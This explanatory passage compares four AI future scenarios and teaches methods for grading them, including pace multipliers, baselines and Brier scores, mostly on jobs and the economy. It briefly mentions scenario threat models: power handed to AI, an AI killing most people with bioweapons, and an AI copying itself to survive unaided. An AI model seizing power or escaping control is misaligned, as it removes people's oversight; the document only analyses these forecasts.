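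### Putting four rivals side by side

*AI 2027* is the fastest of the four rival scenarios compared here, and *Plateau* is the slowest of those with dates. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells *Plateau* in full, with both its endings. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which Rudolf Laine published in early 2025 as L Rudolf L, falls between the two in speed and continues for ten years after *AI 2027* stops.

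In Laine's story, companies almost stop hiring software engineers in 2026 and take on fewer beginners in other office jobs, because not hiring people is much easier than dismissing them. Mass dismissals remain rare even in the early 2030s, when AI does most office work, because the companies are already profitable, nobody knows which employees hold essential knowledge, and online mobs attack firms that sack people. A typical office worker goes to a meeting, checks on the AIs, signs off a few decisions that legally require human approval, and spends the rest of the day chatting or scrolling. Foreign contractors lack the protection that employees have, so Western companies replace call centres in India and the Philippines with AI, and poorer countries can no longer grow rich by exporting services.

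In the months before the 2032 election, about 100,000 Americans lose their jobs directly to robots. In 2033 a new law divides the country into small territories and requires a local licence to sell robot services in each. A man in Prescott, Arizona, can borrow from the government, buy ten plumbing robots and call himself a small-business owner, although AI does the planning and the accounts. Well-connected people soon gain control of the licensing in most places. By 2040 the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times what it was in 2025. Humans make almost no important decisions by then, and governments find it hard to justify spending more than 1% of their resources on people.

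The fourth rival has no dated events. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but gradually. They mean "normal" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they expect wide use to come decades after the inventions that make it possible.

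Narayanan and Kapoor later gave a few dates in a joint statement with three members of the *AI 2027* team. Their statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), set out where the two sides agreed and disagreed. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025, and the last column of the table below also draws on it.

The three stories overlap only until 2029, so the table stops there:

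| Up to 2029 | *AI 2027* | *A History of the Future* | *Plateau* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | Programmer hiring almost stops in 2027; mass job loss in 2028 | Hiring of beginners dries up from 2026; few dismissals | AI assists accountants and programmers; no job figures | People still do most work in early 2029, and beat AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
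| **Growth** | Shares rise 30% in 2026; AI's impact over a decade exceeds the Industrial Revolution's | Shares fall in late 2026; strong US economy in 2028 | US recession looms in 2026; in one ending AI shares crash in 2027 and confidence returns in 2028 | Gradual, as with electricity |
| **State control** | Officials and company leaders decide together in 2027; in one ending they then hand power to AI | EU requires human involvement in many jobs from 2028 | In one ending, the US, EU and China ban the open release of large models in 2028 | No forecast, but recommends audits and openness |
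| **Public opinion** | Protests in 2026, fury in 2027, contentment in 2028 | Brief wonder in 2026; job fears grow, but few voters feel losses by 2028 | AI seems an ordinary tool by 2029, or protests fill major capitals in 2028 | Silent |
| **Schooling** | Silent on schools; AI can do what a computer science degree teaches by 2026 | US higher-education bubble seems to burst in 2026 | Universities test AI teaching assistants by early 2026; silent on schools | Silent |

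The table shows that *AI 2027* and Laine's story have much the same job market until 2027, with experienced staff employed and beginners unable to find work. The stories differ in 2028, when experienced staff lose their jobs in only one of them. Readers could easily miss this if they noticed only that one story has an AI that kills people and the other has robots that do plumbing.

Some cells in the same row still can't be compared directly. A 30% rise in share prices is not a forecast of economic growth, since investors may be paying for profits they expect in 2035. Laine's figure of 5% annual growth in the United States is for 2031–32, after *AI 2027* ends. The clearest disagreement in that row is over share prices in late 2026.

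None of the four scenarios gives a dated account of what happens in ordinary schools, so a head teacher can't judge which was right about them. Omitting a subject isn't the same as forecasting that it won't change. The head teacher can still work out what each scenario's premise would mean for a school, allowing for the lags that school districts have shown so far. In a world like Laine's, for example, parents might stop paying for academic tutoring around 2030, because exam results no longer lead to office jobs. This should be marked in the table as the head teacher's own addition, because an error in it wouldn't count against Laine's scenario.

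### Finding the assumptions behind the differences

In the comments on Laine's story, readers started to look for its assumptions. One wrote that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine replied that it doesn't slow down. He explained that AI does research at unprecedented speed but sometimes has to wait for expensive experiments, and that better AI makes little visible difference because by then "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". Another reader argued that, even allowing for the experiments, superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the point the story reaches in 2027 or 2028.

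The comments treat this as a dispute about how fast AI improves once it does its own research. That explains why Laine's robots arrive in the 2030s and not in 2029, but it doesn't fully explain the difference in office jobs. In Laine's story, employers keep people whose work AI could do, because dismissing them is risky and the companies can afford to keep them. A reader could accept every date in *AI 2027* for AI's abilities and still expect office workers to be employed and bored, as they are in Laine's story. The story therefore makes separate assumptions about how fast AI improves and how employers respond.

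The joint statement divides the disagreement in a similar way. It defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything else humans can do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over their old ones, and industries to hand over work slowly. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, life would not be normal, because the AI would be better than people at the new tasks too.

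The two groups disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

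Points of agreement can also disappear. In November 2025 both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone who quotes the joint statement should therefore give its date.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario relies on a different assumption, that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. But *AI 2027* also has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, so Buterin asks how a few biological weapons could kill nearly everyone in 2030.

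Buterin roughly estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people at once that they are infected by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences each case would lead to at most one new case and the disease would stop spreading. An engineered disease could be worse than measles, and Buterin doesn't claim that people would win easily. He thinks a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

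Buterin says these defences work only if local authorities control their own security, the AI can't switch their systems off, and it doesn't persuade people that they don't need protection. In *AI 2027*, at least the local control is lost before the attack, because officials have handed much of the economy and the armed forces to AI, and the American and Chinese systems have merged. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether power over AI stays spread out in 2028 and 2029, and better air filters wouldn't settle it. Buterin also expects superhuman AI later than 2027, and says his arguments become stronger the more time there is to prepare.

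His question is just as useful for scenarios about work. In many of them, employers get ever better AI while unions, courts and customers stay as they are today. In the insurance city, a policyholder whose claim an AI has rejected could have another AI write a legal appeal in a minute, at almost no cost. If half of all rejected customers appealed, the insurer might need more claims handlers for a few years. A writer who leaves this out should explain why the customers don't have the same software.

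*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts such views on two axes. One is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the obstacles that come after an invention, such as slow organisations. People who take only the power seriously expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, as many heads of AI companies do when they predict a century of progress within a few years. The three researchers take both seriously. They expect the pace of transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities, and they want society to become more resilient.

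*AI 2027* belongs with the heads of AI companies on this chart, at least from 2028 on. *Plateau* gives the obstacles a large role but has much weaker AI. Laine's story has both powerful AI and strong obstacles until the robots arrive, so it is closer to the position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan than its wild ending suggests. The chart doesn't cover Buterin's question, because neither axis shows who has the AI.

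A reader can measure how much each assumption matters by swapping one at a time. Suppose the insurance city's mayor and treasurer disagree about whether half the claims handlers will have lost their jobs by 2035:

| | Mayor | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong AGI by 2032 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the job losses if it comes | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of the job losses if it doesn't | 5% | 5% |
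| **Overall chance of the job losses** | **44%** | **7.5%** |

The mayor's total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%, and the treasurer's is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 7.5%. If the treasurer adopts only the mayor's view of AGI, the treasurer's total rises to 20%. If the treasurer adopts only the mayor's view of how insurers would respond, it rises to 11.5%. Adopting both views raises it to 44%, an increase more than twice the sum of the separate ones, because quick-acting insurers matter much more if there is strong AGI for them to use. The two officials should therefore discuss AGI first. If the mayor persuades the treasurer on that, they should discuss insurers next, because that disagreement would account for the remaining 24 percentage points.

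### Choosing an indicator that separates two scenarios

An *indicator* is a measurable quantity or event that shows which scenario the world is closer to. Suppose a reader gives a fast scenario a 30% chance and a slow one 70%. A certain event has a 60% chance of happening if the fast scenario is right and a 20% chance if the slow one is. The method that updated the shares of the city's storylines gives products of 18% (0.3 × 0.6) for the fast scenario and 14% (0.7 × 0.2) for the slow one. If the event happens, the probability of the fast scenario therefore becomes

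18 ÷ (18 + 14) ≈ 56%

An event that has a 90% chance under both scenarios leaves the reader exactly where they started: 27 ÷ (27 + 63) = 30%. The ratio of the two chances decides how much an event reveals, as the last row of this table also shows:

| Chance if fast scenario is right | Chance if slow scenario is right | Fast scenario's probability if the event happens | If it doesn't | Chance that it happens |
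|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| 4% | 1% | 63% | 29% | 2% |

The event in the last row is unlikely under either scenario, but it is four times as likely under the fast one, so seeing it would change the probability more than seeing the event in the first row. It is still a poor indicator to plan around, because it will probably never happen and we would learn almost nothing from its absence. The event in the first row is informative whether or not it happens.

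Much of the news about AI resembles the middle row. Both sides in the joint statement thought that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They disagree about how well high scores predict performance in real work, so we can't tell from the scores alone which side is right. Both sides also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight in 2029, so a video of an AI booking the wrong flight is no evidence against *AI 2027*.

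An event can help to decide between one pair of scenarios but not another. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some people moved towards the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these people might have misunderstood the thesis, which is mainly about how slowly society absorbs AI. A weak model is hardly evidence of slow absorption. GPT-5 was more relevant to the choice between *AI 2027* and *Plateau*, which differ on how fast AI improves.

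The figures on young workers have the same limitation. According to Fortune, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and has since fallen by more than 4% a year on average. SIEPR reports that unemployment among new graduates rose by 1.6 percentage points in three years, but that AI's effects so far are more nuanced than talk of a "jobs apocalypse" suggests. These numbers count against the view that AI would leave the job market alone. But beginners suffer first in both *AI 2027* and Laine's story, and gradual change is compatible with *AI as Normal Technology*.

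The table of rivals suggests a better event for the city to watch, because *AI 2027* and Laine's story differ on what happens to experienced staff in 2028: "Payroll data for December 2028 will show at least 10% fewer Americans aged 35 to 49 working in the most exposed occupations than in December 2026." A reader might give this a 60% chance in a world like *AI 2027*, allowing for some delay in dismissals, and 20% in a world like Laine's, which are the numbers in the first row. Writing them down now makes it harder to decide afterwards that a favourite scenario had predicted the outcome all along.

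A high overall unemployment rate is a weaker indicator, although it is easier to check. Euronews (2026) describes another scenario, in which AI pushes the United States into recession by mid-2027 and unemployment exceeds 10% by 2028. Office workers crowd into manual and lower-paid jobs, which pushes wages down there too. But American unemployment also exceeded 10% in 1982 and 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and in *Plateau* a trade war causes an American recession. If unemployment passed 10%, a reader would have to check whether the occupations most exposed to AI were losing jobs faster than others and whether the companies dismissing people were still producing as much as before.

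A second indicator adds little evidence if it usually follows from the first. If a second event also had a 60% chance under the fast scenario and 20% under the slow one, and was otherwise independent of the first, the two together would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 30% to 79%. But suppose the second event is that insurers give up office space after dismissing their staff. That follows almost automatically from the dismissals, so the probability should stay close to the 56% given by the first event alone.

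The hardest part may be finding an indicator that could soon distinguish between the scenarios. At a workshop in July 2025, several people from both sides of the joint statement spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They disagreed wildly about the long run, but their near-term predictions largely overlapped. Both teams later said they were working together on measures that could show which of their scenarios was unfolding.

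Until such measures exist, it makes sense to watch the assumptions separately. METR's estimates help with the assumption about AI research. For the one about employers, the mayor and the treasurer could count how many experienced staff at the first few insurers approved to let AI settle claims are still there two years later.

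## Grading a scenario against events

As events unfold, a reader can measure whether they are moving faster or slower than a scenario depicted. The AI Futures Project uses a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. Suppose the insurance city's scenario has insurers cut 600 jobs in its first six months. If they actually take nine months, the multiplier is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and a higher one means they are ahead of it.

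*AI 2027* has leading AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace was 2/6, or about 0.33.

### From a pace to new dates

A grader can use the pace to move the story's later dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and over the course of its 2027 AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, a period its authors call the takeoff. That year begins 21 months into the story and ends 33 months into it. At 65% of the story's pace, 21 months become 32 (21 ÷ 0.65) and 33 become 51, so the takeoff runs from December 2027 to June 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo published this projection in February 2026. Other ways of averaging the same grades gave paces from 58% to 84%, which lead to quite different dates:

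| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The projection assumes that one constant ratio applies to the whole story. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in later years, and with that adjustment their model put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI that speeds up research would quicken the pace. The ratio also can't apply to events with fixed dates, such as the American presidential election in November 2028.

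### The authors' grades

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions. These were the main results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Length of programming tasks that AI completes four times out of five | The central path of the team's April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
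| Leading company's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A steady rise | Well behind |
| Computing power | Fast growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Two of these scores depend heavily on the starting point. The task-length score of 1.04 compares reality with the path the authors' model produced. The pace was only 0.66 when measured against a graph they had also published, which contained an error.

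The speed-up of AI research scored 17%. One of the scenario's authors said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025. Suppose a story has AI make research 1.2 times faster at the start and 1.5 times faster ten months later, but its authors now think the true figure was 1.05 at the start and 1.25 after ten months. The story reached 1.25 after about 1.7 months, so the pace is 1.7 divided by 10, or 0.17. But the true figure rose by 0.20 over the ten months, which is two thirds of the 0.30 rise in the story.

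The range from 58% to 84% comes from different ways of combining the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. For example, if the seven predictions on computing power average 100% and the other eight average 53%, the mean of all 15 is 75%. If computing power is instead one of five equally weighted categories and the other four average 53%, the mean is 62%.

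The authors' choice made sense because they mostly wanted to know how soon AI would reach certain abilities. An electricity company that wanted to know how many data centres to expect should give computing power far more weight, and neither average would be much use to a head teacher.

By July, with more data, the authors' estimate had risen to about 75%. In August they gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the method. By then they had dropped some of the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had proved inaccurate, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in which predictions were counted. They also judged the entries as stories. Early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", seemed very accurate, but mid-2026, in which China nationalises its AI research, seemed fairly inaccurate.

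In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress had reached in 19 months the level it reaches in 24 months in the scenario, which is 1.26 times the scenario's pace. In February, a closely related measure had been at 17% of that pace. METR's estimate is uncertain and concerns one company, but a swing this large is a strong reason not to project any single pace years ahead.

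### Two outside reviews

A year after *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch, the company that had made independent forecasts for the scenario's team, reviewed it. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares passages from the story with events. It gives no score because its author saw no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came. In the story, AI becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to program. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gave the same explanation for the model's hacking ability. This is a strong match because both the event and its cause agree with the story.

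Another match is much looser. In the story's May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to cross certain lines in its work for the Pentagon. The two events have little in common except that safety is unpopular in both. A grader who accepts this match could find one for almost any political quarrel about AI. FutureSearch also noticed that China, a major actor in the story, had done little. The whole comparison moved its author's median date for superhuman programmers by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

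An outside tracker splits *AI 2027* into 53 predictions and gives each a status. One count, from 2026, was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of the story | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the predictions that nobody can test yet raises this to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. All three percentages are correct, so anyone reporting a score should also give the denominator.

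The tracker's maker thought that risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example was Mythos's hacking, which the maker matched to a passage set in early 2027 of the story and called about a year early. FutureSearch matched the same news to a passage set in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. Both passages are about hacking, but the 2027 passage is about an AI that could break into servers, copy itself and survive on its own, and FutureSearch thought Mythos had not reached that level. This disagreement weakens the evidence that risks come first.

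### Grading "AI Takes Some Jobs"

These reviews mostly cover AI companies, the Pentagon and test scores, so anyone interested in work or politics has to grade the social claims separately. The late-2026 entry of *AI 2027* is a good place to start because its period is nearly over. In the table, "early" means the event came before the story's date, and "late" means it came after.

| Claim for late 2026 | Grade in early December 2026 |
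|---|---|
| One company leaves its rivals far behind | Probably wrong |
| Most people accept that AI is the next big thing but disagree about how big | Too vague |
| AI has started to take jobs | Right, but early |
| AI has also created new jobs | Right |
| The stock market has gone up 30% in 2026 | Open until 31 December |
| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Right |
| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | Too vague |
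| People who can manage teams of AIs earn a lot | Too vague |
| Business gurus tell job seekers to put AI skills on their CVs | Too vague |
| Many people fear that AI will take their jobs next | Right |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Probably wrong |
| The Pentagon greatly expands its contracts with the leading company | Right, but early |
| It does so quietly | Wrong |
| Bureaucracy makes it slow to use the technology | Too vague |

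The claim about lost jobs came true well before the end of 2026. Nolan (2025), in *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads*, reported in August 2025 that employers had already linked more than 10,000 American job cuts that year to AI. The trend may be older than the scenario. According to a Harvard study described by Fortune (2025), hiring for both junior and senior roles rose from 2015 to mid-2022, after which entry-level employment stalled and then declined. If AI caused this, the effect could already be seen in April 2025, when the scenario was published, and *AI 2027* deserves less credit for the prediction. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Grows That AI Is Permanently Eliminating Jobs*, describes people who lost their jobs and now earn money training AI systems. This work fits the scenario's wording about new jobs, though probably few readers pictured it.

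"Turmoil" is vague, but the evidence is strong enough to grade it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026) reports that AI now threatens a path into stable, well-paid work that computer science students had relied on for 15 years. Haldar (2026) compares two graphs that seem to conflict. Job advertisements for software engineers have risen sharply since about mid-2025, yet payroll data show the fall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Both can be true if the new jobs go to experienced people, which roughly matches the story. A grader who looked only at advertisements would have marked the claim wrong.

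The protest is easier to judge. Organisers of a march past AI companies' offices in early 2026 put the crowd at up to 500, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, and about 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital against data centres. The larger crowd was at most a twentieth of the size in the story. But people also expressed their distrust in other ways. Parents' protests, for example, helped push New York's schools towards a ban. The authors were right that AI would make people angry and probably wrong about how they would show it.

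The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year before the story's date. The deal became very public after Anthropic was labeled a "supply chain risk," a label that a federal judge blocked. The main obstacle was a political fight, which the entry leaves out.

Five of the 14 claims are right, including the two that came true early. Three are wrong or probably wrong, five are too vague to grade, and one is still open. The score is therefore 5 out of the 8 claims that can be graded, or 5 out of all 14. A few specific words would have fixed most of the vague claims, as in "people whose main job is to supervise AI earn at least 50% more than other software engineers".

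### Grading *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had to look much further ahead. *Introducing AI 2027*, by Astral Codex Ten, says of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as the essay predicted. AI learned to play the board game Diplomacy at a human level three years earlier than in the essay, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda didn't come.

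*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. A reader found 35 predictions in the entries for 2022 to 2024 and gave each 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 in between and 7 wrong. (The bottom row of the published table has 8 in between and 6 wrong, which would make the total 33.) The reader thought technical claims had generally done better than claims about society.

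The entry for 2026 shows the same difference. Most of the evidence for these grades comes from Kokotajlo's conversation with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*:

| Claim for 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | Right |
| They grew out of AI trained on Diplomacy and video games | Wrong |
| People play video games with AI friends who chat about the game | Mostly wrong |
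| Hype grows again and the stock market goes crazy | Too vague |
| AI products have not accelerated world economic growth | Open until the figures for 2026 come out |
| Some workers lose their jobs to automation, much as in the past | Too vague |
| There is a new chip shortage | Right about the shortage, but it never ended |
| Capital is pouring in | Right |
| Companies are building a bewildering number of chip factories | Right, but late |
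| AI propaganda has become more powerful surprisingly fast | Probably wrong |
| Countries have patchy, badly enforced laws against it | Too vague |
| The internet has split into four territories with their own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |
| Western governments are gridlocked | Too vague |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right, but too low |
| Many people treat chatbots as friends | Too vague |
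| Popular chatbots talk about their pain and an unjust system | Mostly wrong |
| Nobody can convince others that they know what chatbots feel | Right, but easy |

Kokotajlo was right that the assistants would arrive, but for the wrong reason. He expected companies to combine language models with game-playing AI. Instead, they trained language models on mathematics, programming and web research. He told Collier that he should have thought more about money, because an AI needs a lot of expensive computing power to follow a video game on a screen, and people would pay little for it. This mistake doesn't matter to a grader who cares only about when assistants arrived, but it does matter to one who wants to use the same reasoning for 2030.

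The largest errors concern politics. In the essay, left-wing and right-wing Americans use different email services, social networks and news sites by 2026, and a Christian group has built a complete set of its own. Kokotajlo explained to Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and steering public debate through their moderation. He assumed that this trend would continue and that there would be a backlash. But such moderation went out of fashion, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. The forecast failed mainly because American society changed direction, which better knowledge of AI would hardly have revealed. A reader had objected in 2021 that splitting up the internet would probably take longer than the essay allowed, and Kokotajlo partly agreed.

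Kokotajlo thinks the propaganda's effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted. Nobody can be sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. "Probably wrong" is therefore a less certain grade for this prediction than for the one about separate internets, which anyone would have noticed if they had appeared.

Some forecasts missed because they were too cautious. Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots, and he has since said that billions already do. A critic who remembers only his failed propaganda forecast might overlook this and conclude that he exaggerates AI's effects on society.

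### Grading fairly

People who grade their own predictions can be honest and still be generous, especially with near misses. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. By 2026 it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. How partial hits are counted matters most in a year with many of them. The predictions made in 2025 had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their success rate is either 20% or 45%. The report gives a reason for each grade and never changes the original wording of a prediction, so readers who find the grades too generous can regrade the list.

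Most of their misses were about timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that within a year access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but it had happened by 2022. They were right much more often about what companies would do with AI (75%) than about geopolitics or investment (38% each). Each group contains only four to ten predictions, but the pattern resembles Kokotajlo's.

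Easy predictions can inflate a score. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that one long passage in *AI 2027*, on how companies give their models written rules of behaviour, was already true when they published it. The reader who graded the 2021 essay therefore also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go by. Multiplying correctness by difficulty gives a score between 0 and 10. The essay averaged 3.37, while the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in an earlier study on the same scale. The comparison is unfair to Asimov, whose predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Difficulty is also hard to judge afterwards, because events often seem obvious once they have happened.

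Vague dates cause arguments that nobody can settle. Under a post by the AI Futures Project, a reader asked exactly when the first two models in *AI 2027* came out, because "Late 2025" on the website seemed to mean December, while a graph in circulation suggested a date in 2026. Labels can also mislead. A chart beside the scenario's late-2026 entry gives "global AI capex" as $1 trillion, which the small print defines as the cost of owning all the computing power in use, built up over several years. Readers who miss that definition may think the figure far too high, since Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites The Economist's figure of more than $400 billion for what large American technology companies spent on data centres and related infrastructure in 2025 alone.

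An AI can save a grader time, but its work needs supervision. The reader who graded the essay gave the same job to OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, without web access. Its correctness grades differed from the reader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2. In one case it invented a prediction for 2030 and graded it in 2025. Newer models would do better, but someone still has to check that each prediction is in the text.

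### Comparing with a baseline

Being right 60% of the time may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the predictions were. A *baseline* is the score that someone with no special knowledge could have achieved by following a simple rule. The simplest rule is to predict that nothing will change.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them were fairly new to the field and expected AI to advance quickly. The last two columns below give the error of the median forecast and the error of assuming no change:

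| Question | Known at the time | Median forecast | Result | Forecast's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
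| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The forecasters easily beat the baseline on two of the three tests. They also beat it on revenue, although they predicted only about half the true figure. On public opinion, they would have done much better by assuming no change.

*AI 2027* made the same mistake. Its biggest numerical error, according to its August 2026 regrade, was in public attention to AI. The regrade suggested that the measure may have been a poor choice, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year before. The doubt is reasonable, because people can be worried about AI and still tell a pollster that prices are the country's biggest problem. But it would be more convincing if *AI 2027* had raised it before the result was known.

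Past frequencies make a better baseline for occasional events. Between 1975 and 2024, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by at least 30% in three calendar years, or nine with dividends included. The story's predicted 30% rise for 2026 therefore had a base rate of 6% or 18%, and the authors would deserve real credit if it came true. They would deserve hardly any for predicting that people will fear losing their jobs, since people have feared losing work to new machines for two centuries.

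For later entries, a crowd's forecast can serve as the baseline. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects estimates from the public and experienced forecasters. Its median forecast has overall American employment up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. *AI 2027* describes mass job loss in 2028. The scenario will have been much more accurate than the crowd if employment falls by 10% that year, and less accurate if employment barely changes.

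### Scoring probabilities

The *Brier score* grades a forecast that comes with a probability. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(probability − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

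The score rewards people for stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that Ohio will allow AI tutoring and states the probability *q*. The score the forecaster should expect is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

For a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, the expected Brier score is 0.30 if they exaggerate and say 100%, 0.25 if they cautiously say 50%, and 0.21 if they say 70%. Lower scores are better, and the honest forecast gives the lowest possible expected score.

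Epoch AI's survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official rating of the danger from its models in several areas. OpenAI raised three of them during 2025:

| Area | Median probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |
| AI acting on its own | 65% | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. The forecasters favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions, but not strongly enough to make up for the third. Three questions about one company are far too few to judge anyone by, and a fair comparison would need dozens.

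A bare story can't get a Brier score, because its sentences have no probabilities. Treating each sentence as a 100% forecast would be unfair. A writer who got seven of ten claims right would score 0.30, worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would get by saying 50% each time. With 70% beside each claim, the same writer would score 0.21. Writers can solve this by giving probabilities for a few important claims in the notes, like the 15% suggested earlier for a 3% fall in the number of Ohio's teachers. If that fall doesn't happen, the writer scores 0.02 on the claim, even though the story said it would.

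Probabilities help only if they represent uncertainty accurately. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answers to questions about AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, many ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of the people could be right, whatever happened. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100%. Carlini found this overconfidence on every question, and could show it before any of the answers were known.

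### Who underestimated AI?

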